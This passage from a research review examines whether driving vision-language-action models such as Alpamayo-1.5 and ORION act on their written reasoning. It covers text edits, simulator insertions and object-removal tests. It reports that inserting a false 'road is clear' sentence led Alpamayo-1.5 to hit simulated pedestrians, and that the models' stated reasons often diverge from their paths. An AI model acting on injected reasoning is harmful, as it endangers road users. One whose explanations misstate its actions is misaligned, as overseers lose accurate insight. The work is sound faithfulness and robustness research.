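| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 (19.0%) | 0.393 (16.6%) | 0.012 (0.5%) | 0.196 (8.3%) | 0.016 (0.7%) | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 (7.4%) | 0.194 (8.0%) | 0.022 (0.9%) | −0.018 (−0.7%) | 0.107 (4.4%) | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 (25.9%) | 0.440 (17.1%) | 0.112 (4.3%) | 0.261 (10.1%) | 0.037 (1.4%) | 2.58 |
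| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 (6.8%) | 0.027 (0.8%) | 0.070 (2.2%) | 0.483 (14.9%) | 0.101 (3.1%) | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 (0.2%) | 0.098 (3.0%) | 0.475 (14.5%) | 0.639 (19.5%) | 0.600 (18.3%) | 3.28 |

Deleting the reasoning text or replacing it with filler affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing the decision it stated. Across their three rows, delete and filler averaged about 16% of the blank-camera response, compared with about 3% for the three changes of decision. ORION's figure for "mistake" is slightly negative, so reversing the decision moved its path no further than rewording it did.

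Averaging the two models makes AutoVLA look less sensitive to meaning than it is. Its response to "mistake" was 8% of its blank-camera response on one dataset and 10% on the other, not very far below Alpamayo-R1's 15%. On both datasets, AutoVLA responded more to the delete and filler edits than to any edit that changed the decision, so this pattern is unlikely to come from something peculiar to the DriveLM scenes.

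Alpamayo-R1 reacted mainly to "mistake" rewrites. This is odd if the model acts on the stated decision, because "swap" and "negate" change the decision too but had only 2% to 3% of the effect of blanking the camera. One possible explanation, which the experiment wasn't designed to test, is that a "mistake" rewrite still refers to things in the scene, such as the truck, while a swapped sentence may refer to a car that isn't there.

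Alpamayo-1.5 gives the best evidence that the text's meaning matters. All three edits that changed the stated decision moved its path well beyond the paraphrase, at 14% to 19% of the blank-camera response, even though the researchers made them differently (a free rewrite, a template and a borrowed sentence). However, deleting the text moved the path only about as far as paraphrasing it did, so the deletion had almost no net effect.

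The simplest reading is that Alpamayo-1.5 can usually produce the same path from the images and vehicle history without its sentence, but that a sentence stating a different decision changes the path. Its own sentence would then normally support a manoeuvre that the model would produce from the other inputs anyway. This is another case of overdetermination, so the sentence's contribution on an ordinary run remains uncertain.

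The way the model works makes this reading plausible. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) used 100 driving clips to estimate which units of Alpamayo-1.5's language backbone matter for writing the sentence and which matter for generating the path. In the late layers, importance for writing was concentrated on the text, while importance for the path remained spread across images, text and vehicle history. If the sentence is removed, the action head still has the images and vehicle history. The importance scores estimate how much the model's training error would change if a unit were missing, so they can't show whether the action head uses what the sentence means.

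The backbone also processes an edited sentence together with the real images, so the internal state it stores for the word "left" depends on the images as well as the word. The action head receives this state, which can still contain information about the original scene.

### What missing text does to a model

The delete and filler edits have large effects on AutoVLA and ORION. This could mean that these models need their reasoning, but it could equally mean that an empty reasoning section disrupts models that have rarely processed one. AutoVLA generates its action tokens as a continuation of everything before them, so replacing the explanation with a row of dots gives it an unusual context to continue from.

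A fairer test of whether AutoVLA needs its reasoning would replace the reasoning with the short stock phrase the model learned to write in easy scenes. That phrase also lacks scene-specific content, but it is normal input for the model. If the path still moved a long way, missing content would be a better explanation than unusual input.

The edits also cover different amounts of text in different models. Edits that change the decision replace the whole sentence for the Alpamayo models, but only the rationale for the action for AutoVLA, and only the planning justification after the recommended action for ORION. ORION's original recommendation therefore seems to stay in the transcript, along with its earlier answers about the scene. If a model is given "stop" followed by a justification for driving on, its action could follow "stop" instead of the justification and still depend on the text.

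Part of the difference between the models may therefore come from the editing. If the delete and filler edits removed all of AutoVLA's and ORION's original text while the decision edits changed only part of it, the delete and filler edits would probably have larger effects even in a model that relied heavily on meaning. A test that changed every statement of the decision, and every description that supports it, would remove this doubt. Until then, the finding that these two models ignore meaning is less secure than the finding that Alpamayo-1.5 responds to it.

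### Whether blank cameras are a fair yardstick

Camera blanking gives each model its own scale, which is better than comparing raw metres. However, the blank-camera response is not the largest response a path can have, so 19.5% does not mean that the text has one-fifth of its maximum possible effect on the path. The vehicle history stays in the input, and a model that keeps roughly the same speed when the images disappear will not move its path very far.

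Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and an edit changes "keep speed" to "stop". If Alpamayo-1.5 followed the edit by braking evenly to a halt over 6.4 seconds, its path would end 32 metres short of the original and the ADE would be nearly 11 metres, more than three times its blank-camera response. A second edit might reverse a nudge, so that the car passes half a metre to the right of its old line's centre instead of half a metre to the left. Following that edit fully would give an ADE of at most 1 metre, less than a third of the blank-camera response. A score of 19.5% could therefore mean that the model followed the second edit almost completely, but would mean that it barely followed the first.

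The division also compares unlike quantities, because the paraphrase response is subtracted from the text effect but no control is subtracted from the blank-camera figure. For example, if rewording alone moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 0.3 metres, the "mistake" edit moved it by 0.94 metres in total, or 29% of the blank-camera response. There are good reasons to subtract the paraphrase response, but the resulting ratio still doesn't measure how much of the driving comes from text and how much from vision. The two shares needn't add up to 100%, and if a model writes new reasoning after its cameras go blank, the blank-camera response includes some effect of text.

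Blank images are also far outside normal driving. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tests Alpamayo-R1 with milder disturbances, applying eight kinds of sensor perturbation to 1,996 clips. When a disturbance changed the explanation, the path deviated 5.3 times as far on average as when the explanation stayed the same. This is a correlation, since a disturbance severe enough to change the explanation may also move the path directly. Graded disturbances would still give a more informative scale than a blank screen, because a tester could tell whether reversing the text affects the path as much as slight or severe damage to the images.

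A more relevant measure would compare the change in path with the distance between the original path and one that carries out the edited decision, counting only movement towards the new decision. ADE counts movement in any direction, and the path can't be assumed to move in the direction the text states. In the same study, the side that Alpamayo-1.5 named in its unedited text hardly predicted which side its path ended on.

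### Whether an edit that contradicts the images should win

In the examples for "negate" and "mistake", the new text given to the model conflicts with the scene. It states that the way is clear while the cameras show a pedestrian, or it recommends a nudge towards the truck. How a faithful model should respond depends on how strictly one defines "faithful".

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) set a very strict standard, calling a model mechanistically faithful only if the scene influences the path entirely through the text. Overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" must therefore produce a right turn, and the images must have no way to restore the original path except through the text. Tang and colleagues set a weaker standard, under which the path should change predictably if a tester removes a critical object from the reasoning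 and stay stable if the tester disturbs irrelevant text.

Under the strict definition, a model that brakes for the pedestrian despite the false sentence in its reasoning is unfaithful. I doubt anyone would want to ride with a faithful model, since it would follow the false sentence and fail to brake.

 

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) show that a car that always followed its reasoning text would sometimes drive dangerously. They checked 150 of Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning texts against the simulated scenes that had prompted them and judged 50 unreliable. Of these, 43 contained claims that the scene didn't support, and seven contained unsafe recommendations, such as nudging left to overtake with an oncoming car in the opposing lane. Only 16 of the 42 texts about lane changes were reliable. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these are not rates for everyday driving.

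A small response to a false sentence is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores its reasoning. Alpamayo-1.5's larger response to "negate" shows that its text has more influence than Alpamayo-R1's, including when the text is wrong, so the larger response is not clearly an improvement.

Editing the text changes the path only slightly, which is evidence against the claim that the stated decision controls the path. A model whose path can depart from its stated decision is safer than one whose path can't, but an engineer can then infer less from that decision about what the car will do.

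### What an average over all scenes can hide

Manalu and colleagues report averages without confidence intervals or a breakdown by scene, so the smallest effects, such as AutoVLA's 0.012 metres for "swap", may be no different from zero. The larger averages are also hard to interpret, because very different models could produce the same average.

An average path change of 0.64 metres could come from a model whose path moves by that much in every scene, which passengers would barely notice. The same average could come from a model that ignores the edit in 94% of scenes but follows a false instruction to stop from 10 metres per second in the other 6%. That model would make dangerous emergency decisions based on its text, and anyone assessing it would need to know in which scenes that happens.

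Qwen's labels already record which decision each edit changed, so separating speed changes from direction changes would be an easy improvement. It would also help to report the share of scenes in which the path moved more than a metre or two in the direction of the new decision.

Robot manipulation results suggest when reasoning text affects actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* measures how much swapping object names in a robot's reasoning reduces its success in four groups of simulated tasks. Success fell by 19.3 percentage points (20.8 in a later rerun) in the group where every task shared one scene and only language determined the goal. It fell by 3.2 to 6.2 points in the other groups, where the scene or the type of task did more to determine the goal. In five recorded attempts at turning on a stove, the robot failed both times the edited text named an object that was present,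 and succeeded all three times it named an absent one. Five attempts are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that text has less influence when the images largely determine what to do, as they often do in driving.

### Models that the edits cannot test

Manalu and colleagues considered three more driving models but excluded them. OmniDrive's planning head doesn't take the reasoning as input. Impromptu VLA writes a fixed planning template, with no scene-specific decision for a tester to reverse. AutoDrive-R2 writes its path coordinates as free text and doesn't state its decision separately, so a tester couldn't edit the decision without disrupting the coordinates.

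Editing OmniDrive's text cannot change its path, so the text can't be a cause of the driving. Testing whether the text accurately describes why the model drives as it does would require changing the scene.

AutoDrive-R2's reasoning might still matter a great deal, because the model generates its coordinates in the same stream of text. It is excluded only because this particular edit doesn't fit it. Impromptu VLA has a more basic problem, because its fixed template provides little reasoning to test for faithfulness.

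The sample of four remaining models therefore favours finding that text affects driving, because in each of them information from the text can reach the planner. Including models like OmniDrive would add effects of exactly zero. Designs like OmniDrive's may appeal commercially, since Tang and colleagues note that long verbal reasoning is too slow for real-time driving and that a faster model may keep the performance gains of reasoning-based training without keeping the reasoning faithful.

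### Newer and conflicting results in driving

In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (November 2026), Oh and Lee trained pairs of vision-language models on accident videos. One model in each pair wrote counterfactual reasoning about the accident before choosing to stop, slow down or keep speed, and the other chose without it. With the reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose correctly in 45.7% of the cases that called for stopping, up from 21.7% without it, but its accuracy in cases that called for keeping speed fell from 59.3% to 45.1%. The training had made the model more cautious in general, which is different from making it better at recognising danger.

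Oh and Lee then cut the counterfactual reasoning out of reference answers and measured the probability each model assigned to the remaining text. The models trained to write the reasoning assigned these shortened answers a lower probability, which Oh and Lee take as a sign that the reasoning helps to generate the decision. This inference has the same weakness as the "delete" edit, because a model that has learned to write a passage will assign a lower probability to answers that omit it, whether or not it uses the passage to decide.

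Chembu and colleagues also put contradictory text into Alpamayo-1.5, but their results directly conflict with the October results. They inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration for the same scene and got nearly identical paths whenever the model had either images or vehicle history. They conclude that the text has no measurable influence on this model's path. An average shift of 0.6 metres on a path tens of metres long might count as "nearly identical", but it is a measurable influence. In simulator tests, Nguyen and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5's text affects its driving, which agrees with the October results, and that ORION's does not.

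## Editing the reasoning text while a simulated car drives

In June 2026, Nguyen and colleagues at Uber tested what happens when the effects of edited text accumulate over a drive. They replaced the reasoning text of ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 while the models drove in the CARLA simulator. They also ran open-loop versions, in which the car followed the plans produced with the original text and they only measured the plans produced with the edited text.

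Nguyen and colleagues' design removes two doubts about the tests on recorded scenes. It replaced everything ORION writes before it plans, whereas Manalu and colleagues changed only part of the text. Nguyen and colleagues also recorded whether each path became shorter or longer, so their results can show whether a sentence about stopping makes the car slow down or speed up.

Most of the tests took place on two routes. One is a city street with buildings on both sides and a traffic light fixed on green, and the other is a plain suburban road that ends in a T-junction. Neither has any pedestrians, vehicles or obstacles, so any sentence about a pedestrian in the lane is false. This is like giving the model in the crosswalk example the images of the empty road together with the pedestrian sentence.

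### How the replacement text enters each model

The researchers replaced all three answers that ORION writes before planning with prepared ones, then let it plan as usual from those and the real images. In the pedestrian version, the prepared answers describe a city street in clear weather with a pedestrian in the lane 10 metres ahead, and recommend slowing down and stopping.

The Alpamayo models write one sentence, so the researchers replaced only that. They ran the backbone over the new sentence one token at a time, so that it stored the same internal state as if it had generated the sentence itself. Each layer of the action head reads the stored state of the corresponding backbone layer, as Kim and colleagues describe. Because the images come before the sentence in the sequence and the backbone processes each token using only what precedes it, the action head receives the new sentence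 with the stored state for the images unchanged.

Both Alpamayo models received the same three sentences. Two recommend stopping, one for a pedestrian blocking the lane and the other for a stationary car blocking it. The third recommends accelerating because the road is clear. All three resemble the models' own sentences in style and length.

The researchers also ran a re-injection control, fixing the random seed so that the Alpamayo action head started from the same noise each time. The stored internal states matched bit for bit in seven runs of Alpamayo-1.5 and four of Alpamayo-R1, and the paths were identical in all 12 open-loop runs of Alpamayo-1.5 and all 10 of Alpamayo-R1. For ORION, the planner inputs matched exactly and the paths differed by less than 2 millimetres after three seconds, a difference the researchers attribute to GPU rounding.

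Any larger shift must therefore come from the new text, not from the procedure for inserting it. Unfamiliar text might still disturb a model regardless of its meaning, so the researchers also tested ORION with scrambled and meaningless text.

### ORION speeds up for an imaginary pedestrian

The table shows how the inserted text changed the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds, averaged over nine random seeds. Negative numbers mean a shorter path. The last column gives the car's mean speed when it followed the edited plans on the urban route, averaged over three seeds.

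| Text inserted into ORION | Urban path (m) | Suburban path (m) | Speed in closed loop (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own text, re-injected | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.45 |
| Stop for a pedestrian | +0.19 | +0.09 | 8.17 |
| Stop for an animal | +0.21 | +0.12 | 8.15 |
| Stop for a red light | +0.22 | +0.13 | 8.18 |
| Accelerate | +0.17 | +0.12 | 6.35 |
| Text from a moment when it braked | −0.43 | −0.31 | 5.43 |
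| The same text with its words shuffled | −0.42 | −0.24 | 5.41 |
| "Depicts", 3 times in each answer | +0.23 | +0.26 | 8.18 |
| "Depicts", 100 times in each answer | −1.22 | −2.44 | 4.17 |
| "Depicts", 150 times in each answer | −3.72 | −5.32 | 3.53 |

With its own text, ORION braked at about 20 of the 199 steps in a run, although the street was empty. With an inserted warning about a pedestrian, it braked at an average of one step per run, and its mean speed was close to the simulation's limit of 8.5 metres per second. The researchers also recorded what ORION would have done with its own text at each step of these runs, and it would have braked at about 43 steps per run. The warning therefore stopped nearly all of the braking that ORION would otherwise have done.

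The pedestrian and animal texts also describe a green traffic light, which might have encouraged ORION to keep going. But the red-light text describes the light as red in all three answers, and ORION drove just as fast with that text. ORION drove more slowly with the text that recommends accelerating than with any of the texts that recommend stopping.

The text that did slow ORION down was one it had written itself while braking on the urban route. That text describes a clear road with one car in the distance and recommends keeping speed. Inserting it at every step lowered the car's mean speed by about 1 metre per second. The text also shortened ORION's planned paths on the suburban road, which looks quite different from the street it describes.

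### An effect of the text but not of its meaning

ORION's text clearly affects its driving, since the images stayed the same and re-injecting its own text changed almost nothing. Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the words of the braking text to test whether its meaning caused the effect. The shuffled text is unreadable, but on the urban route it shortened the path almost exactly as much as the original. On the suburban road it had about three-quarters of the original's effect, so word order may matter a little there.

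On the urban route, the braking text shortened the path by more than 0.1 metres at 67.9% of steps, and the shuffled version did so at 68.5%. These percentages come from the appendix to *VLADriveBench*. The main text gives different percentages for the same condition, which a different cut-off or set of runs could explain. The average shifts in metres are safer to compare because they don't depend on a cut-off.

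Shuffling keeps the same words, so ORION could still have been reacting to a word like "braking" in the scrambled text. The repeated-word test rules this out as a general explanation. The researchers filled all three answers with the word "depicts", which ORION often uses to begin a scene description, repeated to match the length of each answer in the braking text. The path became 0.82 metres shorter on the urban route, about twice the effect of the braking text, and 1.14 metres shorter on the suburban route, about four times the effect.

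The effect also depended on the number of repetitions. Three repetitions per answer lengthened the path, ten hardly changed it, and 150 shortened it by several metres. On the suburban road, the path got shorter with every increase. The urban results were less regular: 30 repetitions shortened the path by 0.40 metres, but 50 shortened it by only 0.09.

ORION therefore behaves much like the wording-sensitive model in the crosswalk example, whose path shifts when its words change, whatever they mean. Nguyen and colleagues call ORION's text epiphenomenal, meaning a by-product that has no effect. That fairly describes the text's meaning, but the text still affects driving, since repeating one word enough times cut the car's speed nearly in half. A long answer might make ORION slow down unnecessarily, and the length or wording of its own answers may have caused some of its braking on the empty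 street.

The effect of length also weakens the comparison between the stop texts and the others. The justification in the pedestrian text has 18 words, and the one in the braking text has 60. Short texts may make ORION drive faster regardless of their meaning, which would explain why three repetitions of "depicts" gave the same speed as the red-light text. Length can't be the whole explanation, because a longer text that mentions a car ahead but recommends keeping speed also raised the mean speed, to 8.13 metres per second.

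A fairer test would compare a stop text and a keep-speed text of equal length. In the existing results, the effect of length could be hiding a small effect of meaning. But ORION's stated decision does not control its path, since three different recommendations to stop all made the car drive faster.

The effect of length may arise in the planning token, into which ORION condenses its answers and the images. When three answers each repeat a word 150 times, ORION processes 450 copies of it alongside 513 image tokens. That many words could change the planning token even if they are uninformative.

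ORION's training also did little to make its driving depend on what its answers mean. Fu and colleagues trained it in three stages and kept the planner frozen during the first. The planner began to learn in the second stage, from examples that contained no questions and answers about the scene. The third stage combined planning with question answering. The explanations came from Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model prompted with the car's next action and asked to justify it, so ORION, like AutoVLA, learned from rationalisations.

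Fu and colleagues present examples in which ORION's path follows its stated decision, and describe them as showing "surprising interpretability". ORION's text agreed with its actions more often than either Alpamayo model's text did, but Nguyen and colleagues suggest that ORION's text and path respond separately to the same images.

### Alpamayo-1.5 slows down when its text recommends stopping

Alpamayo-1.5 responded in the direction the inserted sentences recommended. In open-loop tests, the two stop sentences shortened its two-second path by 0.35 to 0.39 metres, and the accelerate sentence lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The smaller response is unsurprising because a car on an empty road is already free to drive at normal speed.

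A passenger might not notice a reduction of 0.4 metres over two seconds. In closed-loop driving, though, after 5.9 seconds the car was 14.9 metres behind its unedited run with the pedestrian sentence and 20.1 metres behind with the car sentence. If the car braked evenly with the car sentence, it was nearly 7 metres per second slower by then, which is most of the way to a standstill at the speeds in this simulation.

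The gap is larger than the open-loop shifts alone would predict. A car that kept up the slight braking in those plans for 5.9 seconds would have fallen only about 3 metres behind. Vehicle history may account for much of the difference. In open-loop tests, the history always shows normal driving, which makes the model more likely to keep its speed. In closed-loop tests, the history begins to show the car slowing down, and the model may keep slowing because of both the history and the text. Replacing the text for only the first second, then letting the model write its own, would show how much of the braking continues without the false sentence.

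The two stop sentences give different reasons, one citing a pedestrian and the other a stationary car, so comparing them also tests whether the reason matters separately from the decision. Their effects were similar, with overlapping uncertainty ranges of 7.9 to 21.9 metres for the pedestrian and 17.1 to 23.0 metres for the car. This fits a model that responds to the word "stop" and is little affected by what follows it, although a good driver might also brake about equally for either obstacle.

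These results support NVIDIA's claim that the stated decision influences the path, but they provide much less evidence that the stated reason does. To test the reason, an experimenter could keep the decision the same and change where the car ought to stop, for example by citing a pedestrian 10 metres ahead in one sentence and 40 metres ahead in another. Repeating the shuffled-word test on Alpamayo-1.5 would also help, since the researchers ran it only on ORION.

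Alpamayo-R1's path changed in the same directions, but by much less. The pedestrian sentence shortened its two-second path by 4.3 centimetres and the car sentence by 6.6 centimetres, while the accelerate sentence lengthened it by 5.1 centimetres. Each result is statistically significant at the 5% level on its own (*p* = 0.025, 0.008 and 0.037), but only the result for the car sentence would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for testing three sentences. All three shifts are in the expected direction, so the sentences probably have some influence, but a stop sentence that shortens the path by about 5 centimetres doesn't usefully control the car.

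### "The road is clear" with an obstacle ahead

A false all-clear could make a car hit someone, which is worse than the needless stop caused by a false warning on an empty road. Nguyen and colleagues tested false all-clears by placing simulated obstacles in front of a car driven by Alpamayo-1.5. The model stopped for the obstacle every time when it used its own reasoning text. The researchers then replaced that text throughout the run with a sentence recommending acceleration because the road is clear, and ran each scene with four random seeds.

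| Obstacle | Collisions with the model's own text | Collisions with the all-clear text |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the centre of the lane | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car in the lane | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

They explain the results by visual salience, meaning how much an object stands out in the images. On their account, the text can override the images when the obstacle is easy to miss, such as a pedestrian at the side of the road, but not when it fills much of the view, as a stopped car does. The images begin to override the text at a threshold between these two cases.

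The stopped car is an example of how overdetermination can hide the influence of text. A sentence about a stopped car was enough to make Alpamayo-1.5 slow sharply on an empty road, but the model also stopped for a visible stopped car when the sentence described the road as clear.

The pedestrian collisions don't show whether the model needed its own sentence in order to stop. Replacing that sentence with a neutral one, such as a remark about the weather, would also help here. If the car still hit the pedestrian, that would be stronger evidence of a faithful explanation than anything else in these tests.

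Four runs per scene are too few to show a threshold. The difference between four collisions and three could easily be luck, so there is little evidence that moving the pedestrian to the centre helped. The contrast between pedestrians and the car is more convincing. If the type of obstacle made no difference, all seven collisions would fall in the eight pedestrian runs only about 1% of the time. But the four runs of each scene differ only in their random seed, so this contrast might not hold on another road.

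It is also unclear whether salience explains the contrast. A stopped car is larger than a pedestrian, but stopped cars are also far more common in most driving footage than people standing in the road, so the model may have learned a stronger habit of braking behind cars. A tester could separate the two explanations by varying the distance or visibility of one kind of obstacle, for example by using a distant car or a pedestrian in bright clothing. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold probably depends on size, distance and contrast, but they did not measure how.

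The all-clear test also shows something close to the worst case, because the same false sentence is present at every step. A model that writes its own text has a new chance to detect the pedestrian each time. Yu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5's sentences often contain claims that the scene doesn't support, but a false sentence at only one step would give the car much less time to reach the pedestrian. Testers could measure how long an error has to last before it causes a collision by inserting the false sentence for half a second, then one second, then two.

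### How far the simulator results carry over to real roads

NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on footage of real roads, and CARLA's computer-generated streets look different. Nguyen and colleagues say they chose CARLA because of licensing restrictions. They expect the unfamiliar images to weaken the models' vision and give the text more influence, so they treat the sizes of the Alpamayo effects as upper bounds. This is reasonable, and it may help explain why Chembu and colleagues saw almost no movement when they inserted conflicting text into the same model. The collision counts probably also overstate the danger, since a model that recognises pedestrians more easily should be harder to mislead.

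The empty routes also make large effects more likely. On a busy road, a car ahead, a bend or a changing light would constrain the path whatever the text recommends, but on an empty road the main other influence is the model's tendency to keep going. Because the tests had no other traffic and the weather was always clear, they don't show how the text affects an Alpamayo model that has several things to respond to at once.

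Nguyen and colleagues expect the effects to have the same direction on real images, because they think the direction follows from how the action head reads the stored text. That seems too strong. The design allows the text to influence the path, but training determines how, and Alpamayo-R1 barely responds despite having nearly the same design. Still, it would be surprising if a model that brakes for the word "stop" in unfamiliar scenes did the opposite in familiar ones, so the direction of the effects is a safer conclusion than their size in metres.

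ORION learned to drive on data from CARLA, so unfamiliar images can't explain why its driving doesn't respond to the meaning of its reasoning text. However, the closed-loop figures still come from only three seeds and one street.

The distances in metres are also hard to compare between the two designs. The open-loop figures cover three seconds for ORION and two for the Alpamayo models. In closed-loop driving, ORION's plans become throttle, steering and brake commands, and CARLA simulates the car's physical response. For the Alpamayo models, separate software calculates the car's next position and speed from the plan, then places the car there directly. The same planned braking could therefore produce different stopping distances.

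A closed-loop test on more familiar images is technically possible. Yu and colleagues ran Alpamayo-1.5 in NVIDIA's simulator, AlpaSim, on three-dimensional scenes reconstructed from real drives. They recorded the model's text and paths without editing the text, but a test in those scenes could insert the same sentences into the model's reasoning at every step.

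## Removing the object that the explanation cites

To test whether a pedestrian that a driving model cites affects its path, an experimenter has to change the scene, because putting a false sentence into the model only tests whether its words affect the path. Researchers made such changes years before driving models wrote reasons, to find out which parts of a scene a network responds to.

### Masking and deletion before driving models gave reasons

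Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested a network that predicted steering from one front camera and produced an attention map showing how much weight it gave to each part of the image. They grouped the highlighted areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. On two sets of recordings, 62% and 58% of the blobs were spurious. For example, the network might attend to roadside bushes because road signs often stand in such places, but not use the bushes to predict steering.

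This result is a problem for the explanation system that Jinkyu Kim and colleagues built next, in 2018, which tied its text to the areas the controller attended to. If more than half of those areas don't affect the steering, the text can accurately describe the controller's attention and still cite things that didn't influence the steering.

Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, looked for the road user that makes a human driver stop. They trained a network on Honda's recordings of everyday driving to predict "go" or "stop". When it predicted "stop", they deleted one vehicle or pedestrian at a time from about a second of video, and identified the cause as the one whose deletion most raised the "go" score. Their average accuracy was 81.0% in congestion, where the cause is usually the car in front, but only 27.0% for crossing pedestrians. Picking an object at random gave 5.5%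 and 7.1%, respectively.

Li and colleagues also ran into two problems that affect later work. First, when a driver waits behind another car at a red light, human labellers name the car in front as the cause, but deleting that car need not change anything because the light is still red. Second, when several pedestrians were crossing together, deleting any one of them raised the "go" score, although the others were still in the way. Li and colleagues suspected that their deletion method, which masks an area inside the network's image processing, was also weakening the neighbouring pedestrians. The scores fell when they painted each pedestrian out of the image instead, which showed that masking had made each pedestrian look more important than they were.

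Two systems from the French company Valeo search for a small, realistic change that flips a driving classifier's decision, rather than making a chosen change and measuring its effect. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues) keeps the layout of the scene fixed and changes only appearance, such as the colour of a traffic light. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) can also move, add or remove objects. In one of its examples, a classifier predicts that the car may go left, and either moving a yellow car or painting a double line on the road reverses the prediction. Such a search can find influences that nobody thought to test, but it is less suited to checking a particular explanation, because the change it finds may have nothing to do with the reason given.

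Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, deleted road users that should not affect how a self-driving car drives. Five people labelled each scene in a Waymo self-driving dataset, marking every road user that might influence the car. On average they marked 13% of the road users. The researchers deleted all the others and ran several models that predict the car's path from the positions of the road users around it. The models' prediction errors changed by 25% to 38% of their original size.

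None of these models gave a reason in words, so the researchers could not compare a stated cause with the measured one. Manalu and colleagues made that comparison in the same paper that reports their text edits.

### From a sentence to an edited scene

When Alpamayo-1.5's written explanation gives a stopped truck as the reason for nudging right, Manalu and colleagues extract the phrase for the truck and check that it refers to a single physical object that can be removed. A detector that accepts written descriptions finds the truck in the first frame where it is visible. One segmentation model outlines it, and another tracks the outline through the remaining frames. They repeat this for every camera that shows the truck, because a truck removed only from the front view could still be visible from the side. People then review the outlines and correct them by hand.

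To choose an editing tool, the researchers compared three using a sample of 100 edited outputs covering different cameras and object sizes. Five people rated the results from 1 to 5. They first judged how realistic each edited picture looked without seeing the original, then viewed the two side by side to compare them.

| Average rating | DiffuEraser | RORem | ObjectClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism, judged without the original | 3.19 | 3.40 | 4.45 |
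| Removal of the object and quality of the filled-in background | 3.24 | 3.65 | 4.64 |
| Removal of shadows, reflections and glare | 3.21 | 3.44 | 4.67 |
| Preservation of everything else | 3.96 | 4.12 | 4.70 |

ObjectClear got the highest rating on every question. Its biggest advantage was in removing shadows and reflections, which it can do even when they fall outside the object's outline. This matters because the driving model could still infer a pedestrian's presence from a shadow left on an empty crosswalk.

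The researchers also checked the finished edits. They discarded a scene if the object was still visible, if something left behind identified it, such as the red glare of a removed vehicle's tail lights, or if the edit had an obvious flaw. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Removing an object required editing eight or nine frames on average for the Alpamayo models and about five for AutoVLA, because AutoVLA uses fewer cameras.

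They then reran each model from scratch on the edited frames, with the same driving instructions, vehicle history and random seed, so that it wrote a new sentence and planned a new path. They left out ORION because it ran only on the DriveLM scenes, most of which don't contain a single removable object that the model's reasoning would cite.

### The sentence changes, but the path may not follow it

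After the edit, none of the new sentences treated the erased object as still present or relevant. This is good evidence that the models' references to objects depend on the images. A model that mentioned pedestrians at every crosswalk, or inferred them from the car having slowed down, would sometimes have cited a pedestrian who had been erased. But a captioner with no connection to the driving could also pass this test, so passing it is only weak evidence that the stated reason explains the path.

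The sentences might also have changed without the edit. When a model samples its text, the text can cite the truck on one run and the lane markings on the next. Rerunning the unedited scene with other random seeds would show how often the text omits the truck by chance. Chance is unlikely to produce that omission every time, so it can't explain the whole result, but it could explain some of the changes in the stated manoeuvre.

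The paths were less consistent. Manalu and colleagues compared each new path with its new sentence and found some that did not match. In their example, Alpamayo-1.5 first writes that it will nudge right because a stopped truck blocks the left side of the lane. With the truck erased, it writes that it will nudge left because a vehicle is entering from the right, but its path is nearly the same as before.

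The study gives no rate for these mismatches, so they could be common or rare. It was also meant to report how far each removal moved the path, as a share of the blank-camera response, but its findings include no such figures. Without them, readers can't tell whether the cited objects had much effect on the paths or whether the three models differed.

In the truck example, the path did not move when the truck disappeared or when "right" became "left" in the sentence. It should have moved if it depended on either the truck or the sentence, so something else was probably keeping it in place.

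The edit itself may have created the mismatch, because it changes the images but not the vehicle history. If the car had already begun to drift right around the truck, the path may have continued that drift while the sentence reflected the edited images.

Manalu and colleagues could check this without any new edits, because they have each car's recorded positions and could separate the scenes in which the car was still driving normally from those in which it had begun to react. If the mismatches come mostly from scenes in which the car had begun to react, the history is the likely explanation. If they are just as common in the other scenes, the sentence and the path probably depend on different things.

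Left-right mismatches between the explanation and the path are also weak evidence about the effect of removing an object. The side named in Alpamayo-1.5's explanation hardly predicts the side its path takes even in unedited scenes, so many mismatches would appear after an edit that had no effect. Comparing the number of mismatches before and after removal would be more useful than giving examples from after it.

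### Whether the cited object matters more than any other

Erasing almost anything can move a path, so a half-metre shift after erasing a cited pedestrian would not be enough to show that the pedestrian was important.

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, erased every object a detector could find, one at a time, from 210 nuScenes street scenes, producing 3,062 edited images. They ran these through Alpamayo 1 (formerly Alpamayo-R1). The model samples several possible paths for each image, so they averaged the paths separately for the original and edited images, then measured the distance between the two averages.

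| Erased object | Number erased | Average shift in the path (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 |

Removing a hydrant moved the path slightly further than removing a person did, though with only 17 hydrants the difference could be chance. In one scene, the object with the largest effect was a tennis racket. Size seems to explain part of the pattern. The most influential object in each scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, nearly three times as many as the second most influential. Large objects are often close to the car and therefore important, but erasing one also means filling more of the image with invented content.

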